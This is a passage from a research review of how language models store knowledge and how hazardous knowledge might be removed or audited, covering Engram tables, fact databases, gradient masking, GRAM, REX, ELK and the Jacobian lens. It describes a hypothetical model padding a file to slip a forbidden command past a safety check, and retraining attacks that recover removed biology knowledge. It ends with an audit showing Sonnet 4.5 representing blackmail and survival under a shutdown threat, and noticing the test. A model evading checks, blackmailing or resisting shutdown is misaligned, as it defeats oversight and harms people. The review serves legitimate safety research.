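4. **Decide how much to use.** From e, the module computes a key, k, and a value, v. It compares the key with h, the model's current vector at "Wales", which already reflects earlier parts of the text.

The comparison gives a number called the gate:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

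Here h and k have first been scaled to a standard size, d is their length, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The module multiplies v by the gate, applies a small further adjustment and adds the result to the residual stream. The hashing step doesn't use context, so "the Milky Way" retrieves the same rows in an article about astronomy as in one about chocolate bars. The gate lets the model use the rows in the first case and mostly ignore them in the second.

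The main version has 26.7 billion weights, including 5.7 billion in the tables. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size that had more experts and no tables. Both models used the same number of weights on each token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

### What happened when the table was off

Cheng and colleagues tested what the table contributed by switching off its output in the finished model. The model kept 29 percent of its score on TriviaQA, a closed-book test of general knowledge, and 93 percent on C3, a Chinese reading test that supplies the relevant passage. It kept up to 44 percent on other factual tests and at least 81 percent on other reading tests.

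This division is much sharper than the one Merullo and colleagues found, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. They caution, however, that the rest of the model had learned to work with the table, so switching the table off after training created a condition that never occurred in training. They expected this to add noise to tasks that mix several abilities, so they concentrated on facts and reading, where the results were clearest. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reasoning itself, since a reading test mostly requires a model to find and interpret information in the text it is given.

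The fall on TriviaQA also doesn't show that the table holds the answers. The address of a row depends on only two or three tokens, which are often enough to identify a person or place but seldom enough to express a whole question. If the model uses the table to work out that "Wales" in a question refers to Diana, switching the table off would prevent the model from answering questions about her, even if other weights store the facts of her life.

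A transformer can answer factual questions without the table if it is trained without it. The comparison model, which was trained this way, scored 48.8 percent on TriviaQA, while Engram scored 50.7 percent with its table on and about 15 percent with it off. The large drop reflects how Engram in particular learned to rely on its table for facts.

If the table were only a store of facts, it should mainly improve factual scores. The actual gains were different:

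| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Without tables | With tables | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts, often obscure | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 58.0 | 62.7 | 4.7 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
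| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that reasoning improved more than knowledge. The largest gain was in reasoning, and the purest tests of recall barely improved, though the Chinese exams do not fit this pattern. They argue that the table frees the early layers from recognising names and set phrases, leaving more layers for other work. In support, they report that activations at layer 5 of the model with tables most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without them.

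If they are right, the table is separate from the reasoning layers but also helps those layers reason, so a developer who removed it to erase knowledge might also weaken the model's reasoning. A larger table isn't always better. In smaller experiments, models did best when the table held only 20 to 25 percent of the weights that a model doesn't use on every token. When it held much more, too few were left for computation.

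### Looking facts up in a database

Limited-memory language models move facts out of the neural network and into a database of text, whereas a table of learned numbers is still part of the network. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) first had language models mark the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For example, the marked version of "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" has a lookup just before the date, containing the name "Napoleon", the relation "Birth Date" and the value the database should return. The text produced 54.6 million such triplets.

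During training, the model learned to write the name and the relation in each lookup but received no reward for predicting the returned value. It could copy that value from the lookup into the sentence, so memorising it would have helped little. When the trained model needs a fact, it writes a lookup, and the program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value. If nothing matches closely enough, the lookup fails visibly.

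Developers often give ordinary models a search tool, which looks similar from the outside to a separate store of facts. But an ordinary model has already learned many of the facts and may fall back on them, so deleting a document from the search index doesn't delete the knowledge from the model.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Cornell University, replaced the written lookup with a vector. When the model signals a lookup, the program takes the model's current activations and searches for the stored entry with the most similar vector. Each entry is a short piece of text from a source document. Vector queries can carry more context than a name and a relation, and they work for facts that don't fit neatly into triplets.

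Both teams tested their models with the database switched off and compared them with ordinary models of the same size. T-REx tests how well a model completes factual sentences, and TriviaQA is the test used with Engram.

| Model and test | Ordinary model | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues, T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
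| Feldman and colleagues, TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |

With the database off, both models knew less than an ordinary model, as the designers intended. But they still correctly completed a third or more of the sentences in T-REx. Some of these answers may be good guesses, such as the native language of someone with a French name. Others probably come from facts that the marking missed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights, so deleting a database entry doesn't guarantee that the model has lost the fact.

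Deletion did work well for facts that appeared only in marked form in the model's training data. In a test with 200 fictional authors, Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for 5 percent of the data. On questions about those entries, a statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one never trained on that data. The model's other scores didn't fall, whereas a leading unlearning method damaged related knowledge.

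Neither team has shown that a model that reasons well can work this way. Their models have fewer than 400 million weights, far too few for difficult reasoning. The main evidence that they kept their other abilities is that they matched ordinary models of that size on tests of language understanding. Zhao and colleagues say the field still lacks good tests for separating knowledge from reasoning.

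### Separate stores and readable ones

Engram's table is separate enough to be stored on different hardware from the rest of the model. Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion weights in a computer's ordinary memory, outside the processors that ran the rest of the model, and the system slowed by less than 3 percent. But people can't read the table. An auditor can calculate which rows "Princess of Wales" leads to, but each row is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the layers that use it. Changing a row would also affect every other phrase that shares it. Feldman and colleagues accordingly describe learned memories of this type as not directly inspectable or editable.

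A database of text is separate from the model and readable, though not always completely. People can read both the queries and the retrieved text in Zhao and colleagues' system, but only the retrieved text in Feldman and colleagues' system, because its queries are vectors. Without a readable query, an auditor who sees the entry "Paris" would have to consult the source document to find out whether it answers a question about France's capital or about the setting of a novel. The less readable design performed better on PopQA, where a model with vector queries scored 46.5 percent and a model of the same size with written queries scored 26.6 percent.

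A model can also be partly readable without a separate store of facts. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, adds a concept module between the transformer and its final scoring step. The module expresses the model's internal vector as a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder, and many of the concepts have labels that people can understand. People can then see which concepts raised a word's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept.

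Before such a model writes "Paris", for example, someone inspecting the module might see that the concepts for France and capital cities are active. They would not see a record linking the two to Paris, because that association is still somewhere in the transformer's weights. Suppressing the concept of capital cities would affect what the model writes about every capital, so the module is better suited to monitoring or steering a topic than to correcting one fact.

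| Design | Separate store of facts | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Engram | Partly, as a table of vectors | Which rows a phrase uses, but not what they mean |
| Database with written queries | Mostly | The query and the answer |
| Database with vector queries | Mostly | The answer and its source, but not the query |
| Concept module | No | Labelled concepts that contributed to a word |

For correcting errors, the database with written queries comes closest to what Ruthenis and others hoped to find inside ordinary models. But it stores some facts more than once. Feldman and colleagues' database has an entry for every marked mention, about 240 million from Wikipedia alone, so a developer may have to find hundreds of entries to delete a widely reported fact.

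Facts such as birth dates and capitals suit a database because they are easy to mark in a text and look up later, but the skill of adjusting a laboratory procedure when it fails is not easy to store this way. Zhao and colleagues say that extending their method beyond facts about particular entities remains difficult. A model with an empty database could still have that skill in its weights, which is a reason to try confining dangerous knowledge to removable parameters instead.

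## Whether chosen knowledge can be confined to removable parameters

Removing a whole subject, such as virology, depends much less on how a model organises its knowledge than correcting one fact does. Developers only need to know which part holds the subject and be able to delete it without much other damage. Searches for such parts in ordinary models have had little success, but developers can choose a part before training and make the model learn the subject there. Boglioni and colleagues did this with facts about fictional people when they built LACUNA, a test of unlearning methods, and other researchers have tried it with real topics.

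### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The simplest way to keep a subject out of a model is to remove it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for hazardous biology in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training data. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas several hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards added after training.

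Filtering works only as well as the labels that decide what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology is set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A looser filter would keep more harmless text but let more hazardous text through. A filtered model also has one fixed set of knowledge, so if a biosecurity laboratory needs a version that knows virology, the developer has to train a second model, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

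### Gradient routing

At each step, ordinary training calculates a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would most reduce the model's error on the current text, and then adjusts every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking some of these adjustments depending on the text, so that chosen material changes only a chosen part of the network.

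In one experiment, researchers let predictions of the word "California" update only the weights that write to a single number in the residual stream. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted the updates for those words. They call this effect absorption. Once part of a network has begun to specialise in a subject, it also helps to predict related text, so the rest of the network gets less training signal to learn the subject. If absorption is reliable, developers don't have to label every relevant document.

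Cloud and colleagues also tried to isolate virology knowledge in a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69). The researchers then repaired the model with a little general training and retrained it on two virology documents. Its error was still 0.18 above the original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on general text. The method had put some virology knowledge in the chosen neurons, but much else also depended on them.

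### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, separates a subject more cleanly. It works as follows:

1. **Reserve some parameters.** In the main experiment, these were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in every block.
2. **Sort the training text** into documents that are clearly about the subject, documents that clearly aren't, and the rest.
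3. **On text about the subject,** let the whole model make predictions but update only the reserved parameters.
4. **On clearly unrelated text,** switch the reserved parameters off, so that the others learn to work without them.
5. **On the rest,** train the whole model normally.
6. **After training,** set the reserved parameters to zero.

The 2024 version blocked the error signal as it travelled back through the network, which also disturbed learning in other layers. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate every gradient as usual and discard the unwanted ones just before updating the parameters.

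They first tested the method by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. To imitate labelling mistakes, they put some of the Spanish stories in with the unsorted text. With 1 percent of the Spanish mislabelled, deletion removed the language almost as well as perfect filtering would have. The method also left the model's English somewhat worse, about as good as that of a filtered model 80 percent of the way through training.

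The advantage over filtering grew with the number of labelling mistakes. In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was mislabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage into the remaining parameters was equivalent to learning from less than 1 percent of the mislabelled text. A model trained on filtered data would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved parameters even when its updates were not restricted to them, which is direct evidence of absorption.

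The second test was more realistic. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. Many articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology, so the researchers compared the method with two filters. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For each kind of text, the table shows how much training an ordinary model would need to do equally well, relative to a full training run.

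| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95–96 percent less | 7 percent less | 10 percent more |
| Filter out related subjects too | 95–96 percent less | 67 percent less | 15 percent more |
| Selective masking | 99 percent less | 38 percent less | 5 percent less |

Masking removed the most knowledge of biology and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the broad filter did. On general topics, masking did slightly worse than ordinary training, while the filtered models did better because the saved training time went to other articles.

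*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to separate knowledge in this way. Repeated passages could update only one group of neurons in each MLP layer, and all other text could update only another group. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before any neurons were deleted, and deleting the first group did more damage as training went on. Shilov and colleagues let about 90 percent of the non-biology text update every parameter, which may be why their method reduced performance much less.

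### How much retraining brings the subject back

To see whether the biology was gone or only suppressed, Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology. They counted how much biology text it needed to predict biology as well as a model that had never lost it:

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
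| Filter out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter out related subjects too | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so the masked model needed retraining on about two-thirds of that amount. This is good evidence that the method removed most of the knowledge. However, when the models started from equal general ability, the masked model's error fell faster at first than that of the model filtered for biology alone. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the method removed some of the biology only superficially.

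Developers might also want to keep the full model, with nothing deleted, for trusted users. But the settings that removed biology best also made the full model poor at biology. An ordinary model would have matched its biology performance with 85 percent less training. With looser settings, an ordinary model would have needed 30 percent less training to match the full model and 88 percent less to match the public version left after deletion. The looser settings made the full model much more useful but left somewhat more biology in the public version.

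### Larger tests in 2026

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, reports the largest test of this approach in models trained from scratch. Its method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general weights and the virology module together. The module always learns from the text, but the general weights learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).

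That experiment used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering had, with little effect on general text. Developers can keep or delete each module independently, so one training run gives 16 models that would take 16 runs to produce by filtering.

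Roland and colleagues score a model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same text equally well, so 0.5 means halfway. When they removed the labels from half of the training data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the deleted subjects, while filtering scored 0.85. With complete labels, GRAM did about as well as a simpler method that trains a model on general text only, then adds a small removable adapter for each subject. GRAM's advantages were that it tolerated missing labels and several modules worked well together, whereas combining adapters made the model worse.

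The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the deleted subjects. But Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. A regulator worried about what a model can help somebody do should care more about that absolute level than about the gap with ordinary models.

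Their retraining test was also mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, one-eightieth of what the 800-million-parameter model was originally trained on. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more text to recover some of the knowledge, as would also happen with a filtered model. Anthropic states in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

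In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) show that the removable knowledge can be much narrower than a subject. They trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each MLP layer, 500 neurons were active for every article, and each article also had its own set of 100, picked at random from a shared pool of 8,000. They did not block any gradients. A fact that appears in only one article tends to be stored in that article's neurons because few other articles change them, while facts that many articles repeat are stored in the 500 that are always active.

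Switching off an article's neurons removed the facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like retraining without the article. But developers have to decide before training what counts as one source, and Ghosal and colleagues say that removing anything that doesn't match a predefined source is an open problem. If someone discovers a new hazard after training, there may be no corresponding set of neurons to switch off.

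### Moving hazardous knowledge in a trained model

All of these methods require training a model from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead try to move hazardous knowledge within a model that already has it. Their method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. It has four steps:

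1. **Add eight experts to each layer.** These are copies of the experts that hazardous text uses much more than general text does. Weaken the originals.
2. **Train on both kinds of text.** Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text runs without them. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and other text elsewhere.
3. **Delete the new experts.**
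4. **Clean up what remains** with RMU, the unlearning method that Shilov and colleagues found easy to reverse. It scrambles the model's internal vectors for hazardous text and tries to leave the others unchanged.

The researchers tested three models with 26 billion parameters or more on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 percent:

| Model tested | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
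|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| After deletion only | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| After clean-up only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| After deletion and clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

Deletion alone left between 65 and 84 percent of each model's score above guessing, so most of the knowledge needed to answer the questions was still in the other parameters. Jin and colleagues attribute this to incomplete forgetting in the original experts and to knowledge in parts that the second step never changes, such as attention. The new experts did hold some of the knowledge, since deleting the same number of original experts from Intern-S2 hardly affected its score. But the low final scores depend heavily on the clean-up.

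Later training shows how lasting each step is. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, with life-science material left out:

| How they fine-tuned | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After clean-up only | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| After deletion and clean-up | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| With the new experts put back, then deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

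In the second row, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their scores before the clean-up, so the clean-up had apparently suppressed their remaining knowledge without removing it. Deleting the experts had a more lasting effect, since models that had only the clean-up recovered much further.

The third row shows the procedure that Jin and colleagues recommend to developers, and it beat all the unlearning methods they compared. The restored experts absorb much of what the model relearns, so deleting them again removes it. However, people who download the public model don't have those experts, so their fine-tuning may give results closer to the second row. Someone who deliberately retrained the model on hazardous text might recover even more.

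### Measuring what a model can no longer do

Shilov et al. and Roland et al. both measured how well their models predicted text, which is only loosely related to how much the models could help someone cause harm. In one of Roland et al.'s tests, a model that had never seen children's stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, presumably because most of each story is ordinary English. A virology paper likewise contains a lot of ordinary scientific prose. A score of 0.60 on virology therefore doesn't mean the model kept 60 percent of its virology ability, and nobody knows what score would be low enough to be safe.

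Shilov and colleagues checked that their masked model was worse at predicting many words in biology articles, not just a few technical terms. Their models were too small to give meaningful results on questions about hazards. Jin and colleagues used such questions, but recognising the right answer among four is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work.

### Subjects without clean boundaries

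Even with a perfect method, someone would have to decide which knowledge to remove. Cloud and colleagues note that ordinary biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Removing only text about weapons might leave enough for a model to work out the rest, but removing everything relevant would make the model useless for biology.

The experiments show this drawback on a small scale. On ten biology and health subjects in a general exam, Intern-S2 scored 68.2 percent after deletion and clean-up, compared with 85.8 percent after clean-up alone. Its scores on the other subjects differed by only one point. A hospital could hardly rely on the public version, though it might get access to the full one. Anthropic accepts that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

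A model may also infer what it no longer stores. Ghosal and colleagues found that a model could still predict some facts after the removal of the only article that contained them, and so could a model retrained without that article. This is the right result for a copyright claim, because the model has lost whatever it got from the article alone. But if the knowledge is hazardous, deleting every document on the subject may not be enough. More capable models can probably infer more, and none of these experiments tested a frontier model.

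Users can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

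A reader of the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could rederive missing knowledge. Roland and colleagues replied that it would, because attackers would have to feed the model large amounts of virology, which takes more computing power, and a company running the model on its own servers could notice. Once a company has published the weights, however, anyone can run the model without being monitored.

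## Whether stored knowledge tells an overseer what a model will do

Suppose a software company uses an AI model to write and deploy code. An automatic safety check is meant to scan every new file for dangerous commands, but it skips files larger than one megabyte. The model learned this in training from an old bug report, so its weights hold the fact (safety check, skips, large files).

The company's security engineers may know the same fact, and it does no harm in their heads or in the model's weights. The model might never use it, or might use it to tell the engineers what to fix. The fact becomes dangerous only as part of a plan, for instance if the model pads a file with blank lines to get a forbidden command past the check. To predict what the model will do, overseers have to find out four things:

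| Question | In the example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| What has the model stored? | The check skips large files | Weights |
| What is it using now? | File size, while it writes a file | Activations |
| What does it say? | "I added blank lines for readability" | Output, including written reasoning |
| What does it aim at? | Getting its file past the check, or keeping dangerous code out | Weights and activations, though no established method reads goals from either |

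A model that knows about the check's flaw can use that knowledge without mentioning it, or mention the flaw without intending to exploit it. Even seeing the model use the knowledge doesn't show what it is trying to do, because it needs the same knowledge to write a helpful bug report as to pad the file. The model may also not have stored the fact at all. If it can read the check's source code, it might notice the flaw halfway through a task, and even a perfect list of its stored facts would not include it.

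Reading the store would still be useful. If auditors find that the model has stored information about the flaw, the company can repair the check without first working out what the model intends. And if a plan needs a fact that the model doesn't have, can't infer and can't look up, the plan will fail. Stored knowledge is therefore some evidence of what a model could do, but much weaker evidence of what it will do.

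### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, asked how people could get a model to report its knowledge of the situation in front of it. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a hypothetical SmartVault, a building in which an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through cameras. The system's predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the cameras will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The predictor may have inferred that the diamond is gone, but the video it predicts looks normal.

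People therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on situations simple enough that people know the right answers. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor's internal state represents about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the human simulator as carrying over only the observations from the predictor's model of the world and filling in everything else the way a human would.

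The two reporters give the same answers whenever people are right, as they are throughout training. Their answers differ when something makes the camera footage misleading, which is when people most need the reporter.

ARC's *ELK prize results* considers two worlds with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening and not only on the video. This excludes the simplest human simulator, but a reporter could also pass by varying its answers with some hidden detail unrelated to the diamond.

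Installing more cameras would help in practice, but ARC was not satisfied with that approach because a sophisticated enough system might fool all of them. ARC also thought it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

Ruthenis claimed that access to a system's whole world-model would solve this problem, but the system's stored facts alone would not be enough. The SmartVault's weights might hold the general knowledge that a picture can fool a camera, but the system works out that the diamond is gone only while processing a particular case, so people would have to look for that conclusion in its activations.

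Reading a store also requires translating its items into human concepts. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Suppose researchers find an internal item that is active whenever a file is safe, and label it "safe file". If they tested it only on files that the check had judged correctly, the same evidence would fit the label "file that will pass the check". The two labels differ for large files that contain dangerous commands, which are unsafe but pass the check. A store would solve the problem only if somebody had already matched its items to the right human concepts, including in cases that people can't judge.

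### Facts that models hold but do not express

Models can also fail to state ordinary facts that they appear to have. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared what three models could express with what researchers could read from their activations. They needed one measure of knowledge for both, so they took a set of possible answers to each question, had some method score them, and counted pairs:

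knowledge of a fact = share of (right answer, wrong answer) pairs in which the right answer scores higher

The external methods used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method was a probe, trained on other questions, that read the model's activations after it processed a question and a proposed answer.

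One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
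| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gekhman and colleagues asked each model about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The probe's knowledge score was higher than every external method's, in every model and for every kind of fact. It was 40 percent higher than the best external score on average, ranging from 14 percent higher in a Llama model to 57 percent higher in Gemma.

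For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9 percent of questions. An auditor who saw only the 1,000 wrong answers to such a question would probably conclude that the model had not stored the right one.

Gekhman and colleagues treat the result as a limitation in how models generate text, and compare it to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. It doesn't mean that the models were hiding anything on purpose. The researchers didn't test every external method, so a better way of asking might close some of the gap. The three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

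The probe also needs somebody to propose the answer. It can identify "Volvo Buses" as correct, but it can't produce the name. An overseer who suspects that the company's model has stored the one-megabyte limit could use a probe to check, but wouldn't discover the limit this way without first thinking to ask about file size.

### Logging beliefs and goals

An overseer would rather have a record they can use without already suspecting something. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes thought logging, which would list a system's propositional attitudes over time. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the check skips large files", and an attitude is the system's relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers allows looser versions of these attitudes, so even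 a thermostat can have the goal of reaching 70 degrees, whether or not it has a mind.

The log's advantage over a list of active concepts is easiest to see with two models that are both using the fact about the check:

| Entry | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | The check skips files over one megabyte | The check skips files over one megabyte |
| Goal | Unsafe code never runs | My file runs today |
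| Intention | Report the flaw | Pad the file |

A tool that listed only concepts might show "check", "file" and "size" for both. In Chalmers's own example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

Chalmers also distinguishes standing attitudes, which a neural network would hold in its weights, from current ones, which it would hold in its activations. The distinction applies to goals as well as beliefs, so a model's weights could hold standing goals that even a perfect reading of the facts stored there would miss.

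A complete log of standing beliefs may be impossible. Anyone who believes that the check skips large files arguably also believes every statement that joins this claim to another with "or", and there are infinitely many such statements. Chalmers suggests logging only current attitudes, the most significant ones, or those that match a search. These logs don't require propositional modularity, the separate storage of beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues debated, because a system can have beliefs and goals without being built around them.

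Each existing method supplies part of a log. Causal tracing and probes can deal with whole propositions, but researchers have to choose each proposition in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into a few active features out of millions, don't require that choice, but they mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. Chalmers describes one attempt to join concepts together, in which some probes identify names and countries in a model's activations and another probe finds which belong together, as in LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Written reasoning already comes in sentences and sometimes includes goals, but it can be incomplete or wrong about why a model acted. The biggest gap is goals, because researchers can train a probe for beliefs on statements they know to be true or false, but they have no comparable list of a model's real goals. Chalmers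 expects the project to take decades.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a cheap way to log the concepts a model is currently using. Most of its experiments are on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, looks for internal directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. The researchers build one lens for each layer:

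1. Run the model on a text and take the vector at one position in that layer.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the vector would change each number in the final vectors, at that position and all later ones. The resulting grid of sensitivities is a Jacobian.
3. Average these grids over many positions in 1,000 texts. Call the average J.
4. To read a new vector, h, multiply it by J and apply the model's usual final scoring step, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

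The logit lens described earlier skips the multiplication by J, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer. The J-lens corrects for differences in coordinates, so it gives readable results at earlier layers. The averaging is just as important, because a representation's effect can vary with the text. In a question about legs, an internal representation of a spider may push the model towards "eight", but over many texts its most consistent effect should be to make the model more likely to say "spider".

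Combinations of a few such directions make up what the researchers call the J-space. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The readings make sense only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. In the final layers, they turn into predictions of the next word.

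### A small workspace for reports and reasoning

The J-space is small, but it seems to control what a model can report. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Replacing the soccer direction with the one for rugby made the model answer "Rugby". The researchers then split fuller representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 percent of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest.

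The model also uses these representations in its reasoning. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it must first identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appears in the lens even though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time.

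Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the readable store of knowledge in Claude to the workspace in global workspace theory, an account of the human brain in which many separate processes have access to selected information through a small shared workspace. In the paper's clearest example, a single edit replacing France with China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The paper argues that the edit could not have had this effect if Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

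That is evidence for a shared representation of the country while the model is answering. It doesn't show whether the model stores "Beijing" once for every use, since each kind of question could draw its answer from different weights. The sharing was also less complete than the example suggests, as the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

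Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

They also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero when they removed the directions from enough layers, and it got much worse at answering general knowledge questions in its own words. It kept more of its ability to solve mathematical word problems if it could write out its working, presumably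 because the text then contained the intermediate results.

### What the lens found in audits

The researchers applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read the emails about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and fragments of "blackmail". At the shutdown notice, it showed "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, so the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested.

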